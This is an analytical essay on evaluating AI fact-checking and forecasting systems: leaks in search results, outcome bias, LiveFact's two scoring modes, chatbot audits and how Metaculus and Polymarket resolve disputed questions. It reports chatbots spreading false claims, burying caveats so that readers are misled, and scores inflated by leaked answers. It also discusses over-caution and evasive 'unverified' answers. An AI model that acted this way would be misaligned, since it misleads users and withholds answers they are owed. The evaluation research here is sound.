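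Pages that reveal the answer make a forecaster look far better than it is. El Lahib and colleagues tested a model on 93 questions, each with at least one such page. With clean pages, the model's Brier score was 0.242, hardly better than the 0.25 it would get by always saying 50%. With strongly leaking pages, it was 0.108. The average effect over all questions would be smaller, because the researchers chose these 93 for their leaks.

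Newer search services have the same weakness. Tao, Li and Fan (2026), in *ForecastGym*, recorded search results for prediction-market questions in September 2026, while the questions were still open. They repeated some of the searches with date filters after the outcomes were known. Depending on the service, the filtered results effectively revealed the outcome for 43%, 60% or 92% of the questions. Some of these may be false alarms, since their AI judge also flagged 10% of questions in the results saved while the questions were open. Only 36.8% of the pages they collected had a date, so a date filter either loses most of the evidence by dropping undated pages or lets leaks through by keeping them.

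Some developers add further safeguards. The system in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) combines a date filter, a language model that checks for leaks, date limits on its data tools and a block on the sites that settle each question. *OracleProto* (2026) reports that 1.37% of 10,000 search results still leaked after its filtering. That is a large improvement, but a system may read many results for one claim. If leaks were spread at random, a system that read 50 results would see at least one leak about half the time.

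Excluding fact-checking sites stops a system from copying the most obvious answers, but it misses pages elsewhere that repeat a fact-check's verdict. Glockner and colleagues found a Pinterest post repeating that a story about the singer Merle Haggard's will was fake news. A broader filter removes more of these pages but also removes legitimate evidence. *Towards Automated Fact-Checking of Real-World Claims* (2025) describes a search that excluded well-known fact-checking sites and any result containing words such as "debunk", and it returned nothing for 667 claims. Neither filter would have removed the investigator's report on the depot, because it is not a fact-check.

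A frozen collection replaces the live web with stored documents, so any later model can take the same test under the same conditions. *Forecast-Dojo* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses 18.8 million news articles and shows a model only those dated on or before the day of its forecast. The dates are again the weak point. They come from the articles' own publication or modification records where these exist, so an article could still leak later information if an editor changed it without updating its record. *Forecast-Dojo* also keeps only questions on which the collection had enough evidence for an informed forecast. Applied to news claims, that rule would remove the depot claim on its first morning, when the right answer was "unverified" because the evidence was missing.

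Saving search results while a question is open avoids the dating problem, since nothing saved on 4 March can contain news from 5 March. Tao and colleagues did this every two days for 150 questions. Saving the results also preserves the search engine's ranking of the pages, which later events can change. However, the saved pages depend on which searches somebody ran and which service they used. Four out of five web addresses in Tao and colleagues' collection came from only one of the four services. Tests on saved results also cannot measure whether a system would have searched differently.

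Newer claims block memory, but only until developers train the next model. Like training on late outcomes, they also favour claims that settle quickly.

Recording verdicts before anyone knows the outcome closes both channels, and *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) calls it the ideal way to test a forecaster. It also prevents a subtler leak, which arises when evaluators choose questions after the outcome is known. A company that closed in 2024 generates little news in 2025, so a test built from 2025 news would rarely include a question about its 2025 results. The presence of a question about a company therefore suggests that the company survived. Evaluators avoid this leak if they choose each claim on the day it appears.

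This approach is slow. An evaluator could not mark the two AI systems' answers from 4 March against the final label until 14 November, and by then developers might have replaced both systems. If the evaluator had saved the pages that the systems read, they could give the replacements the same evidence, but those models might already have learned about bay six in training.

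## Judging by what was knowable and by what proved true

Suppose the evaluator saved both AI systems' answers on the morning of the Verrow fire, so later knowledge could not have influenced them. Someone still has to decide what counts as a good answer. The answer "true" turned out to be correct, but at 8:15 the evidence supported only "unverified".

A verdict that fits the evidence available at the time can later prove wrong, and an unsupported one can prove right. The table below gives an example of each combination, two from the depot fire and two from real tests. In *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), every chatbot that the US broadcaster NPR tested rejected a false story that Ukraine had bombed one of its own historic monasteries. The British fact-checking charity Full Fact (2026) found Grok presenting a video of a fire in Saudi Arabia as footage of Tel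 Aviv.

| | Right in the end | Wrong in the end |
|---|---|---|
| Supported by the evidence then | Chatbots reject the story that Ukraine bombed the monastery | The site rates the depot claim false on 5 March, on the fire service's word |
| Unsupported by the evidence then | An AI system calls the depot claim true at 8:15, citing fires in other cities | Grok says that a video of a Saudi fire shows Tel Aviv |

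Final labels distinguish only the columns, and evidence-bound labels only the rows. The cautious system's "unverified" fits the top row but neither column, so an evaluator with only final labels must count it as a miss or leave it out.

### Outcome bias

People tend to judge a decision partly by its outcome. In *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (1988), the psychologists Jonathan Baron and John Hershey described medical decisions and gambles to students and told them how each had turned out. In one case, a doctor went ahead with a heart operation that would relieve a man's pain and lengthen his life, although 8% of patients die from it. Students thought better of the decision if the man lived than if he died, even though the doctor had known the same facts in both versions. When asked, the students said outcomes should not count. An evaluator who reads the investigator's report in November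 could likewise see insight in the 8:15 answer of "true" that wasn't there.

Knowing the outcome can distort evidence-bound labels too. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff found in 1975 that people who knew an event's outcome overestimated how likely it had looked beforehand. Someone who sets the label for 4 March after reading the report may see signs of a battery fire that nobody could have recognised that morning. The safest course is to set the label on the day, or to give the old evidence to annotators who don't know the outcome.

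### What each label rewards

The main argument for evidence-bound labels is that they reward sound judgment, which a system can repeat, rather than luck. Take 100 claims that nobody can settle when they first appear, half of which turn out true. A system that always answers "true" matches 50 final labels, while one that always answers "unverified" matches none. A developer who rewards matches with final labels is therefore training the system to guess. Annotators can also assign evidence-bound labels without waiting for final ones. They could have labelled the depot claim on the afternoon of 4 March, eight months before the report, and could label the claim about the sleeping watchman, which will never have a final label.

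However, an evidence-bound label counts any verdict that follows the best evidence of the day as correct, even if that evidence was misleading. A system that only repeated official statements would get full marks on 5 March. If fire services often name the wrong cause on the first day, evaluators can detect that only by using final labels.

Final labels are also fairer to a system that detects evidence its labellers miss. Suppose that on 5 March one system had compared the witness's account with time-stamped photographs, found that the witness arrived too late, and answered "unverified". A labeller who missed this would have marked the system wrong for disagreeing with the fire service. Such cases will matter more as AI systems become better than their overseers at reading evidence.

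Luck is a smaller problem over many claims. One correct verdict is almost no evidence of skill, but the chance of getting 80 or more out of 100 even-odds claims right by guessing is less than one in a billion. This holds only if the claims are independent. A hundred claims based on the same police briefing may all turn out true or false together.

The evidence-bound label is therefore better for rewarding or correcting a single answer, while final labels are better for deciding how far to trust a system across hundreds of claims. An evaluator who keeps both can also count the verdicts in each of the table's four cells. Many supported but wrong verdicts suggest that the system relies on sources it should not. If unsupported verdicts prove right more often than guessing would explain, the system may have used evidence the labellers missed, or later knowledge may have leaked into the test.

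### Marking the same verdicts both ways

LiveFact, published by Xu and colleagues in April 2026, lets an evaluator mark the same answers both by what was knowable and by what proved true. Every midnight in November 2025, a program collected stories from the "World" section of Google News. Xu and colleagues removed duplicates and minor items, which left 737 events. They then gathered 25,064 search results about these events and sorted them by the test's three cut-off dates, which run from three days before the headline to three days after it.

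OpenAI's o4-mini wrote the 4,392 claims from this material, with nearly equal numbers of real, fake and ambiguous ones. The model under test receives a claim, a short note on the people and places in it, and the evidence up to one cut-off. The evidence consists of headlines, outlet names and dates, without the article text. The model answers "Real", "Fake" or "Ambiguous".

Classification Mode scores the answer against the claim's fixed label, while Inference Mode scores it against the claim's label at a given cut-off date. At the earliest cut-off, that label is still "Ambiguous" for 3,698 claims.

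The table gives the accuracy of six of the 18 models in Inference Mode. For the earliest cut-off, it also gives macro-F1, an average that weights each label equally. The last row, calculated from the label counts, is for a program that always answers "Ambiguous".

| Model | Three days before | Headline date | Three days after | Macro-F1, three days before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 66.7% | 79.5% | 82.0% | 54.5% |
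| GPT-5.1 | 68.4% | 78.5% | 80.8% | 53.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 80.7% | 76.3% | 77.3% | 64.2% |
| Qwen3-32B | 82.8% | 71.5% | 71.9% | 60.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 78.7% | 50.2% | 50.1% | 60.3% |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 23.7% | 66.9% | 69.4% | 33.5% |
| Always "Ambiguous" | 84.2% | 36.4% | 33.9% | 30.5% |

At the earliest cut-off, the program that ignores the evidence is more accurate than all 18 models. The same happens in the December 2025 edition, where answering "Ambiguous" every time would be right for 83.7% of claims and the best of eight models scored 82.8%.

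Xu and colleagues measure a model's awareness of uncertainty by subtracting its accuracy in Classification Mode from its accuracy in Inference Mode at the earliest cut-off. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, has the largest gap, 38 points, and they call it "Uncertainty Aware". But a model that always answered "Ambiguous" would have a gap of 51 points. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on the later dates is also a reason to doubt that it was weighing the evidence well. It scored about 50%, when always giving the same answer would score between 32% and 36%.

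Under macro-F1, the score for always answering "Ambiguous" drops to 30.5%, because that answer never identifies a real or fake claim. Llama-3.1-8B still ranks third of the 18 models on macro-F1 at the earliest cut-off. A model can score well at that cut-off by answering "Ambiguous" most of the time and picking out some of the 694 claims that the early evidence already settled. Its score does not show whether it would change its other answers once later evidence arrived.

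A better measure would be the share of claims a model judged correctly at both cut-offs. The published figures set bounds on this share. GPT-5.2 was right on 80.7% of claims three days before the headline and 76.3% on the day, so it was right both times on at least 56.9%. Llama-3.1-8B was right both times on at most 50.2%.

LiveFact's overall ranking has a related weakness. It averages 12 scores, two of which reward a model for matching the final label three days before the headline. Xu and colleagues themselves warn that a high score on these two can reflect "clairvoyant guessing". Without them, GPT-5.2 rises from fourth place to a virtual tie with the leader, Qwen3-235B, at 76.8% each.

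### What LiveFact leaves out

The two modes differ much less after the earliest cut-off. Before the headline, their labels differ on 2,225 claims, but many of these concern events that had not happened yet, which nobody would have asked a chatbot to verify. By the headline date, only 125 claims, under 3% of the total, still lacked the evidence that would later settle them. The other "Ambiguous" claims were ones o4-mini had written to stay unsettled. On the morning of the depot fire, the event was over but its cause was still unknown. LiveFact has no cut-off for the first hours after such an event, because its headline-date evidence covers the whole day.

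It also has no label for evidence that supports a wrong verdict. The dated label is always either the final label or "Ambiguous", so a verdict of "false" on 5 March would count as an error in both modes. The table's cell for supported but wrong verdicts is empty by design.

The paper's own authors checked the labels, going through every claim at least three times. To decide whether early evidence was enough for a correct verdict, they had to know which verdict was correct, and that knowledge invites hindsight bias.

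The scores also make the line between "Fake" and "Ambiguous" look clearer than it is. o4-mini was instructed to write fake claims that the evidence did not support, and ambiguous ones that were hard to confirm but did not contradict the evidence. Headlines alone would hardly settle either of the claims it wrote for a story about Chinese astronauts stranded in orbit. The fake claim cited a leaked bulletin saying that they had used over 65% of their emergency oxygen, and the ambiguous claim was that Beijing had delayed a docking by 45 minutes to suit the television news.

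On the headline date, GPT-5.2 correctly rejected 1,157 of the 1,390 fake claims, called 147 ambiguous and only three real, and gave no answer to the other 83. Xu and colleagues conclude that leading models now err through excessive caution. In one of their examples, the claim was that a senior US diplomat had privately demanded that Israel free exactly 200 Palestinian prisoners. GPT-5.2 answered "Ambiguous" because the coverage did not clearly corroborate the claim. Xu and colleagues say the evidence contradicted it. But GPT-5.2 had only headlines, which seldom rule out a private demand, so its caution was reasonable.

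### Before and after a fact-check

Full Fact questioned five models about false claims and fake pictures circulating online, before and after it published its own articles on them. The models were ChatGPT, Grok and three versions of Google's Gemini (2.5 Flash, 2.5 Pro and 3.1 Pro). In its results, published in August 2026, Full Fact lists 39 major errors, 33 from before its articles appeared and six from after. Some entries name several models, so there were more than 39 wrong answers.

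Full Fact asked about one video that people were sharing as footage of a "Unite the Kingdom" march in May 2026. ChatGPT and all three Gemini models accepted this description, but the video showed a march from the previous September. After Full Fact's article appeared, only Gemini 3.1 Pro repeated the mistake. The two older Gemini models continued to label an AI-generated picture of Earth from the Artemis II mission as real. One of the six later errors was new, with Grok wrongly answering that Zohran Mamdani was not mayor of New York.

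The drop from 33 to six suggests that published fact-checks help, but it does not measure how much. Full Fact does not say how many claims it put to the models, so readers cannot calculate an error rate for either stage. The models may have repeated Full Fact's articles, found other coverage published in the meantime, or simply answered differently the second time. A comparison group of rumours that Full Fact had investigated but not yet written about would help separate these explanations. Full Fact also used the developer interface to reach the models, so people using the ordinary apps may have received different answers.

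Evidence was also sometimes available before Full Fact published its article. The September march had taken place eight months before the one in May, and a checker who found the earlier footage could have rejected the caption at once. The four models that accepted it were therefore wrong both by what was knowable and by what proved true. For such claims, testing a system before the fact-check is published measures whether it can find and use evidence that nobody has yet used to reach a verdict. We can learn little from such a test about claims like the one about the depot, for which the decisive evidence was not yet public.

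### Other tests on breaking news

Auditors have reached very different conclusions about chatbots and the news, partly because they ask different kinds of questions. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026) describes a test of six chatbots on 2,100 multiple-choice questions, written from BBC reports published the same day in February 2026. The best, Gemini 3 Flash, answered 95.6% correctly. Answers were graded against the BBC's reporting, so a chatbot that repeated a BBC mistake would have been marked correct.

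In part of the test, the researchers added one false detail to each question. Four leading models had scored between 88% and 96% on normal questions. With the false details, Grok 4 scored 70.0% and GPT-5 only 19.0%. Gemini 3 Pro noticed 80% of the false details but gave the right final answer only 55% of the time. Grok 4 noticed 59% but gave the most right answers, because its searches often found the correct facts anyway. An evaluator would prefer Grok 4 when judging only final answers but Gemini 3 Pro when judging whether the system spotted the false detail.

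NPR asked six chatbots about 15 false stories that Russia, China, Iran or their allies had spread since December 2025. Each chatbot got two questions per story, one neutral and one that assumed the story was true, and the chatbots debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time. To count as a debunking, an answer had to begin with a correct denial, analyse the story accurately and reach the right conclusion. NPR would therefore have counted "I cannot confirm this" as a failure. That is fair for stories that fact-checkers had already refuted, but it would be wrong for claims made in the first hours of a fire, when the truth may not yet be known. Because every story was false, a chatbot that denied everything could also have scored 100%.

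Changes in the news can change a chatbot's score. NewsGuard, the company that supplied NPR's false stories, also audits chatbots regularly. Its *July 2025 — AI False Claim Monitor* (2025) suggests that the chatbots did better that month partly because there was less breaking news. In June, events had moved faster than the fact-checks that the chatbots could find. Its *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) reports that 11 chatbots repeated false claims more than 28% of the time in January 2026, down from 35% in August 2025. The drop could be due to better chatbots, but it could equally be due to a change in the claims or the news.

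Public broadcasters came closest to assessing accuracy and support separately. For the European Broadcasting Union's *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, journalists in 18 countries rated more than 3,000 answers to news questions. According to Tech Brew's *News summaries from AI chatbots have major accuracy problems* (2025), 31% of the answers had significant sourcing problems and 20% had significant inaccuracies. At least 11% therefore had significant sourcing problems without significant inaccuracies. Someone checking only the facts would have passed those answers, although readers had no sound way to verify them.

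### When "unverified" is the right verdict

"Unverified" is the right verdict when a competent checker could not have defended either "true" or "false" after a reasonable search of what was public at the time. If such a search would have settled the claim, "unverified" is evasive. The standard covers only published evidence because a chatbot, unlike a journalist, usually cannot phone the fire service, for example.

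The right answer can therefore change within hours. After a passenger was nearly sucked out of a Ryanair plane's window, people shared a picture that seemed to show the broken window. In *Fake image of Ryanair plane*, Full Fact rejected the picture as AI-generated, noting that it did not match real photographs of the damage. A checker might have had to answer "unverified" before those photographs appeared, but that answer would have been too weak afterwards.

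Missing evidence can also settle a claim if a true version would have left public traces. NPR asked Meta AI whether thousands of Ukrainian soldiers treated in France had stayed there illegally. Meta AI attributed the claim to the French magazine *Le Point* and mentioned only in the sixth paragraph that it had found no official confirmation. *Le Point* had never published the story, which came from a video impersonating the magazine. An answer with such a late caveat does not count as "unverified", because a reader who stops after the first paragraph will believe the claim.

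A verdict of "unverified" is more useful when it includes what information is missing. At 8:15 on 4 March, a system could have answered that no investigator had entered the depot and that the fire service had not named a cause. The reader would then have known what to wait for, and an evaluator could have checked both statements that day. An answer like "details are still emerging" is less useful because it fits almost any story and gives neither of them anything specific to check.

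Developers who try to reduce evasive answers can easily end up with more wrong ones. Cybersecurity Help's *AI chatbots now twice as likely to spread false claims* gives NewsGuard's figures for August 2024 and August 2025. Chatbots declined to answer 31% of prompts in the first audit and none in the second, while the share of prompts on which they repeated a falsehood rose from 18% to 35%. The share on which they did neither grew from 51% to 65%. The headline that falsehoods had doubled is correct for all prompts, but among answered prompts the share rose less, from 26% to 35%.

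Web search can have the same effect. In *Fact-checking AI-generated news reports*, Yao, Sun and Xue (2025) gave GPT-4 search results for claims taken from invented news stories. It left fewer claims undecided, but it gave more incorrect verdicts as well as more correct ones. Even when the search returned nothing, GPT-4 often guessed instead of declining. The models were from 2024 and newer ones may behave differently, but the experiment shows why an evaluator should check what replaced the refusals before treating a drop in them as progress.

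An evaluator can tell caution from evasion by mixing settled and unsettled claims in one test and repeating it as evidence arrives. A system that calls everything "unverified" will fail on the settled claims, and one that never does will fail on the rest. Repeating the test matters because a system may give the right answer on the first day and keep giving it after new evidence has made it wrong. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, Full Fact staff put the same 22 questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks and found that the chatbots sometimes presented outdated information as current. On the depot claim, a system that answered "unverified" on 4 March deserves credit, but it should lose that credit if it still gives the same answer on 15 November.

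## How forecasting platforms decide what happened

Nobody could mark the depot verdicts against a final label until someone declared that the investigator's report had settled the claim. This step is called resolution, and in Verrow it was so easy that it hardly looked like a decision. Forecasting platforms have to take more care over it, because their users win or lose points or money on the result. Before anyone makes a forecast, the platforms publish resolution criteria, which state what counts as "yes", by what date and according to which source.

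Metaculus users state probabilities and earn points for accuracy, and the platform's staff decide each outcome. On Polymarket, traders buy shares that pay $1 if an outcome happens and nothing if it doesn't. In a serious dispute, the holders of a cryptocurrency vote on what happened.

### From draft to resolution on Metaculus

Any registered Metaculus user can propose a question, and volunteer moderators edit it or send it back. *Question writing and submission guidelines* asks writers to define their terms, name an authoritative source that will still exist when the question is resolved, and say what should happen if it doesn't. It also asks them to apply a test devised by the political scientist Philip Tetlock, which is whether a clairvoyant could say definitively if the criteria had been met. "Will Country X be at war with Country Y?" fails this test because countries now seldom declare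 war and the question doesn't specify what else would count.

The claim that the Verrow watchman was asleep passes this test, even though nobody can settle it, but the claim that the town "ignored" warnings fails. Metaculus recommends replacing a question that fails with several narrower ones. Rather than ask whether the United States will decline as a world power, a writer might ask whether it will lose first place in the International Monetary Fund's GDP rankings and whether the dollar will stop being the leading reserve currency.

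Each question has an open date, a close date after which nobody can change a forecast, and a resolution date. The resolution date is often only a guess at when the answer will be known, so the deadline in the question's text is the one that counts. If the answer becomes certain early, the staff can move the effective closing time to an earlier point, when the answer was still in doubt, so that people don't earn points for forecasts made after it was known.

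Once a question is open, Metaculus discourages changing it, since people have already forecast on the old wording. Administrators may still add a clarification, and are most likely to when the question is new or when the addition fills a gap without altering the meaning. A user who complains about the wording only after the question has closed must meet a higher standard of evidence.

Only administrators can resolve a public question. Besides "yes" and "no", Metaculus gives them two ways of declining to answer:

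| Resolution | When it applies | A Verrow example |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous | The question is clear, but what happened is not | The fire melts the battery in bay six, and the investigator cannot name a cause |
| Annulled | What happened is clear, but the question does not fit it | "Will the depot reopen by 1 June?", when the town opens a new depot under the old name two miles away |

Questions that can't be resolved because of inadequate evidence or faulty wording are not scored. Until April 2023 Metaculus labeled both kinds "Ambiguous", so anyone studying its older questions cannot tell from the label alone whether the problem was the evidence or the wording.

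One ground for annulment that matters a good deal for news is that a question can resolve "yes" but has no clear way to resolve "no". For example, a leaked letter could prove that a minister privately threatened to resign, but hardly anything could disprove it. If the platform waits for proof and annuls the question when none arrives, the only scored outcome is "yes", so forecasters do best by answering close to 100% whatever they believe. A deadline such as "no, unless a national newspaper confirms it by 30 June" fixes this, but the answer then depends partly on what newspapers report.

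Administrators can also re-resolve a question if the first resolution was wrong given the information available at the time. If later information might matter, the question's writer can provide for it in advance. For example, a question about an election might resolve when the race is first called, so that forecasters get prompt feedback, and re-resolve if the final count differs. Fact-checks can likewise be wrong from the start or be overturned by new evidence.

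### Letter, intent and the choice of source

Metaculus compares its criteria to a legal contract and resolves questions by the written text whenever it can. If a question's background section conflicts with the criteria, the criteria take precedence. The argument for this strictness is that forecasters who relied on the text would unfairly lose points if administrators ruled by what the writer had meant. The forecasts would also be less useful, because people would have been answering different questions.

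The argument for following a question's intent is that a literal reading can produce an answer nobody wanted. Metaculus does sometimes follow intent. Read literally, "Will a nuclear detonation occur in a Japanese City by 2030?" has been true since 1945, but Metaculus would take it to mean the next detonation. Yet when a question asked whether Facebook would introduce a feature explaining its news feed recommendations before 2026, and Facebook turned out to have one already, the administrators resolved it as ambiguous. The cases probably differ because every reader knows about 1945 and makes the same correction, whereas some of the Facebook forecasters may have known about the feature and others not. Intent seems a safe guide when all careful readers would infer the same one, but when they would not, leaving the question unscored does less harm than choosing between their readings.

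Naming a source raises a similar problem. A question about electoral votes "according to the Electoral College" is about what that body decides, but one about Covid deaths "according to the CDC", the US public health agency, is about the deaths themselves, with the agency's count as a proxy. If a source becomes defunct, obsolete or inadequate, Metaculus tries to replace it with an equivalent unless the question forbids this, so a writer who cares only about what the source publishes has to say so. If someone had asked on 4 March what caused the Verrow fire "according to the fire service", the answer would have been "diesel pumps" on 5 March, but there would have been no answer a week later.

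Questions about official statistics can be hard to settle because statistics offices revise their figures. Suppose a question asks whether unemployment was below 4% in January, and the office publishes 3.9% in February and corrects it to 4.1% in April. Using the first figure settles the question quickly and permanently, but it rewards forecasters for predicting an early estimate. Using the revised figure is more accurate, but the question then needs a cut-off date because the office may revise the figure again. Either rule works if forecasters know it beforehand.

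When no wording can define an outcome clearly enough, a platform can name people to decide it. For questions that might rank among its most important 1%, Metaculus uses Resolution Councils, which consist of one or more named individuals with authority to decide. The AI Forecasting Resolution Council, announced in 2019, was an early attempt to have AI researchers resolve technical questions that a layperson could not. A council lets a platform ask about important things that are hard to define. However, forecasters must then predict the judgment of particular people, and professional fact-checkers rating the same claims have agreed with each other only about two-thirds of the time.

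Platforms can also resolve a question to a probability. Manifold, a play-money market, lets a question's creator settle it at, say, 70%. Polymarket has a rarely used outcome that pays both sides 50 cents a share. This even split still affects traders differently, since one who paid 90 cents for "yes" loses 40 cents and one who paid 10 cents gains 40. A percentage can also be ambiguous. "70%" might mean that a battery probably started the fire, or that the town's conduct mostly fits the word "ignoring". More evidence could change the number in the first case, but in the second it depends on how someone defines "ignoring".

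### How Polymarket settles a dispute

Polymarket leaves most of its resolutions to UMA, a system built on a cryptocurrency of the same name. Polymarket describes the steps as follows:

1. Somebody proposes an outcome and puts down a bond, typically $750.
2. For the next two hours, anyone can challenge the proposal by putting down an equal bond. If nobody does, the outcome stands.
3. A challenge leads to a fresh proposal. If nobody challenges that one, it stands.
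4. A second challenge opens a debate of 24 to 48 hours, in which people post evidence on UMA's online forum.
5. Holders of UMA tokens vote for about 48 hours, and Polymarket pays out on the result.

A disputed market takes four to six days to resolve. The winner of the dispute recovers their bond and receives half of the loser's, so frivolous challenges cost money. Polymarket may also publish "additional context" after trading has begun, but it says these clarifications cannot change the fundamental intent of the question. None of this applies to bets on whether a price will rise within a set period. For those, an automatic feed supplies the starting and ending prices, and a tie counts as "up".

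Votes are weighted by the number of tokens behind them, and voters on the losing side forfeit some of their tokens to the winners. The scheme is meant to encourage honest voting, but it rewards voting with the majority. When the facts are plain, the honest vote is also the majority vote, since everyone expects everyone else to vote for the truth. On an arguable question, a voter who thinks the rules imply "no" but expects most others to vote "yes" will do better by voting "yes".

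Voters can bet on the markets they judge. Chepkova (2026), in *Polymarket’s Arbitration Model Faces Conflict-of-Interest Questions*, summarises a *Wall Street Journal* analysis which found that some had done so. Yellow's *Polymarket's $7M Ukraine Ghost Returns As Israel Bet Sparks Outrage* reports that this happened in more than 300 disputes, nearly one in five of those examined, and that in most disputes the ten largest wallets held over half the votes. A stake does not prove that anyone voted dishonestly, but a fact-checking organisation would be unlikely to let staff rate a claim while they had a bet on the rating.

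According to the same source, Polymarket defends the system by saying that only 0.2% of its contracts ever reach a UMA vote and that the system spreads authority across a transparent framework. Its founder, Shayne Coplan, has conceded that the process is "messy" and promised fixes. The 0.2% figure is reassuring about ordinary contracts, but it is little evidence of how good the votes are, because the contracts that reach a vote are those where somebody thought the answer was worth disputing.

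Since September 2025, Polymarket has been able to limit proposals on a given market to people with a record of accuracy. UMA's *Managed Proposers Update* (2025) reports that wrong proposals fell by 59% and disputes by 68% in a first-month comparison. The restriction probably spares traders some careless proposals, but it doesn't change the later vote.

Kalshi, Polymarket's American rival, settles each contract itself under published terms. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission supervises the exchange, so a trader who loses there knows who made the decision and which regulator to complain to. The investor Nic Carter argues in Yellow's report that Polymarket should take the same responsibility instead of leaving it to anonymous token holders. An in-house decision is not neutral either, since the company has customers and a reputation to protect, but it is easier to hold one named company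 accountable for its reasoning than the anonymous holders of several hundred wallets.

### Did Strategy sell bitcoin by 31 May?

Strategy, a company known for accumulating bitcoin, had not sold any since December 2022. Polymarket offered a contract on whether it would sell any by 31 May 2026. On 1 June the company told the US securities regulator that it had sold 32 bitcoin, for about $2.5 million, between 26 and 31 May.

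By then, somebody had already proposed "no", according to Protos' *Strategy's BTC sale sends Polymarket into disarray*. Traders challenged that proposal and the next one. Meanwhile, Polymarket added a note to the market page: "Confirmation achieved outside of the market's time frame does not qualify." The Block's *Polymarket faces backlash over disputed Strategy bitcoin sale market* (2026) quotes one trader who objected that "a filing date and a transaction date are different things". Another claimed to have lost $500,000 by betting on "yes" on 1 June, while the market was still open. On 3 June the token holders voted "no".

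A reasonable argument for that result is that a market that accepts late proof can never safely pay out on "no", because a company might reveal a sale months later. But the usual remedy is to write a second date into the criteria, for example "sales up to 31 May count if the company discloses them by 30 June". Polymarket published its rule about confirmation on 1 June, after the deadline had passed and the sale had become public. For questions about when something will happen, Metaculus instead uses the date the event met the criteria, even if the evidence becomes conclusive later.

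The case also shows how a yes-or-no format can turn missing evidence into a "no". A careful fact-checker would have rated "Strategy has sold bitcoin this week" as unverified on 31 May and as true on 1 June. The evidence never supported "false". But the contract could only pay one side or the other, with no "unverified" outcome, so it resolved to "no" because there was no public proof by the deadline.

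Two traders, William Wood and Thomas Bush, sued Polymarket, Coplan and others in the New York Supreme Court on 3 July. They allege breach of contract and deceptive practices, according to The Block's *Two traders sue Polymarket over disputed resolution of Strategy bitcoin sale market* (2026). They say that the market's rules made information from Strategy the primary source, and that Polymarket in effect imposed a new condition after the event. They want the $1 a share that a "yes" would have paid, among other damages. Polymarket had not publicly responded to the allegations when The Defiant's *Traders Sue Polymarket CEO Coplan Over Strategy Market Decision* appeared. Polymarket's general defence of token voting does not address the complaint about the added note.

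### The "permanent" peace deal

A larger dispute followed within a fortnight. Polymarket had been taking bets on whether the United States and Iran would reach a permanent peace deal, with separate contracts for different deadlines. The two countries announced an agreement on the weekend of 13–14 June, and Bloomberg's *Polymarket Traders Clash Over $345 Million Iran Peace Market* (2026) reported that traders could not tell whether the agreement was enough for a payout. The $345 million is the total trading volume across all the deadlines. It counts a share again each time the share changes hands, so the amount that depended on the answer was smaller.

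One of the two points in dispute was whether the deal was permanent. The rules required an agreement to state that hostilities "have ended or will permanently cease", or otherwise clearly signal a lasting end to them. An explicitly temporary truce did not count. The memorandum declared an "immediate and permanent end of military operations". It also committed both sides to negotiate a final agreement within 60 days and left the question of Iran's nuclear programme unresolved. On 17 June, Donald Trump called it a memorandum of understanding and added, "If I don't like it, we'll go back to shooting at them."

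The other point was timing, which mattered only for the contract with a 15 June deadline. CTech's *Was the Iran deal real?* explains that this contract required either an official signing or unequivocal public confirmation by both governments. Trump was filmed signing the document on 17 June, two days late, so a "yes" had to rest on the announcements. The Block's *Trump comments fuel dispute over Polymarket's $120 million 'permanent' Iran peace deal* (2026) reports that supporters of a "yes" pointed to Trump's statement on 14 June that the deal was "now complete" and to confirmation from Iran's Supreme National Security Council. The losing side replied that the US government had issued no official statement that the agreement was signed, and that Iran had said before the deadline that issues remained to be negotiated.

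The token holders voted "yes", and Polymarket paid out accordingly. Ynetnews' *Bettors threaten lawsuit over Polymarket’s Iran deal ruling* puts the final volume at $479 million across all the deadlines, of which about $260 million was in contracts affected by the ruling and $177 million in the 15 June contract alone. Some of that money arrived during the dispute. 杨 points out in *Polymarket伊朗和平合约陷争议* that trading stays open while the token holders deliberate, so people could bet on how the vote would go.

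Omer Aganihu, who lost about $2,300, analysed the vote and found that seven of the 565 participants held 50.3% of the voting power and that all seven had chosen "yes". "Yes" would probably have won without them, although critics conclude that those seven people decided the matter. According to The Block, more than 99% of the voting power had backed "yes" while voting was still under way. If that share held to the end, about 98% of the power outside those seven wallets also went to "yes". The concentration is still a weakness, because a small group could decide a closer vote. Aganihu also linked at least three wallets that voted "yes" to bets on "yes".

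The near-unanimity is odd. The text supports either reading on permanence, and the case for "no" looks at least as good on timing. If 565 people had judged independently, more of them would probably have disagreed. The reward for siding with the majority may partly explain why so few did, though the evidence can't show how much.

The contract depended on what the two governments had agreed, not on whether the peace would last, so Ynetnews is wrong to treat the continued fighting as proof that the answer should have been "no". But the case shows the danger of using a market's outcome as a reference label. A dataset builder who stored "yes" beside the words "permanent peace deal" would be teaching systems that the war had ended for good. Polymarket tells its traders that the title describes a question and the rules define how it resolves, so anyone who copies an outcome has to copy the rules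 too.

The same problem arises outside diplomacy. In December 2025 traders disagreed over whether Polymarket's own American platform had gone "live" when the company opened it to a small group of testers. Bloomberg's *Polymarket Is Struggling With a $59 Million Bet About Itself* (2025) reported that this dispute also went to a vote.

### Making a vague claim resolvable

Fact-checkers can adopt forecasting platforms' drafting habits without adopting the betting. Suppose that on 10 April, five weeks after the Verrow fire, an opposition politician posts, "The government has abandoned the scheme," referring to the invented Clean Bus Fund, which gives towns grants to buy electric buses. An evaluator wants to know whether AI systems judge the claim correctly.

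"Abandoned" might mean that ministers had cancelled the fund, that they had stopped paying for it, or only that nobody had heard of it for a while. The evaluator has to pick something observable. It is best to do so before looking up the answer, so that hindsight does not influence the choice. A first draft could look like this:

| Part | Draft |
|---|---|
| Wording | On 10 April, was the Clean Bus Fund closed to new applications, with no published date for reopening? |
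| Main source | The transport ministry's page for the fund, saved that day |
| Fallback source | The national auditor's next report on the fund |
| Last date for evidence | 31 December, provided that the evidence describes the position on 10 April |
| Revision | Re-resolve if the auditor later finds that the ministry's page was wrong |
| Ambiguous | The sources conflict, or no reliable record survives |
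| Annulled | The ministry had already merged the fund into a larger one, so that it no longer took applications of its own |

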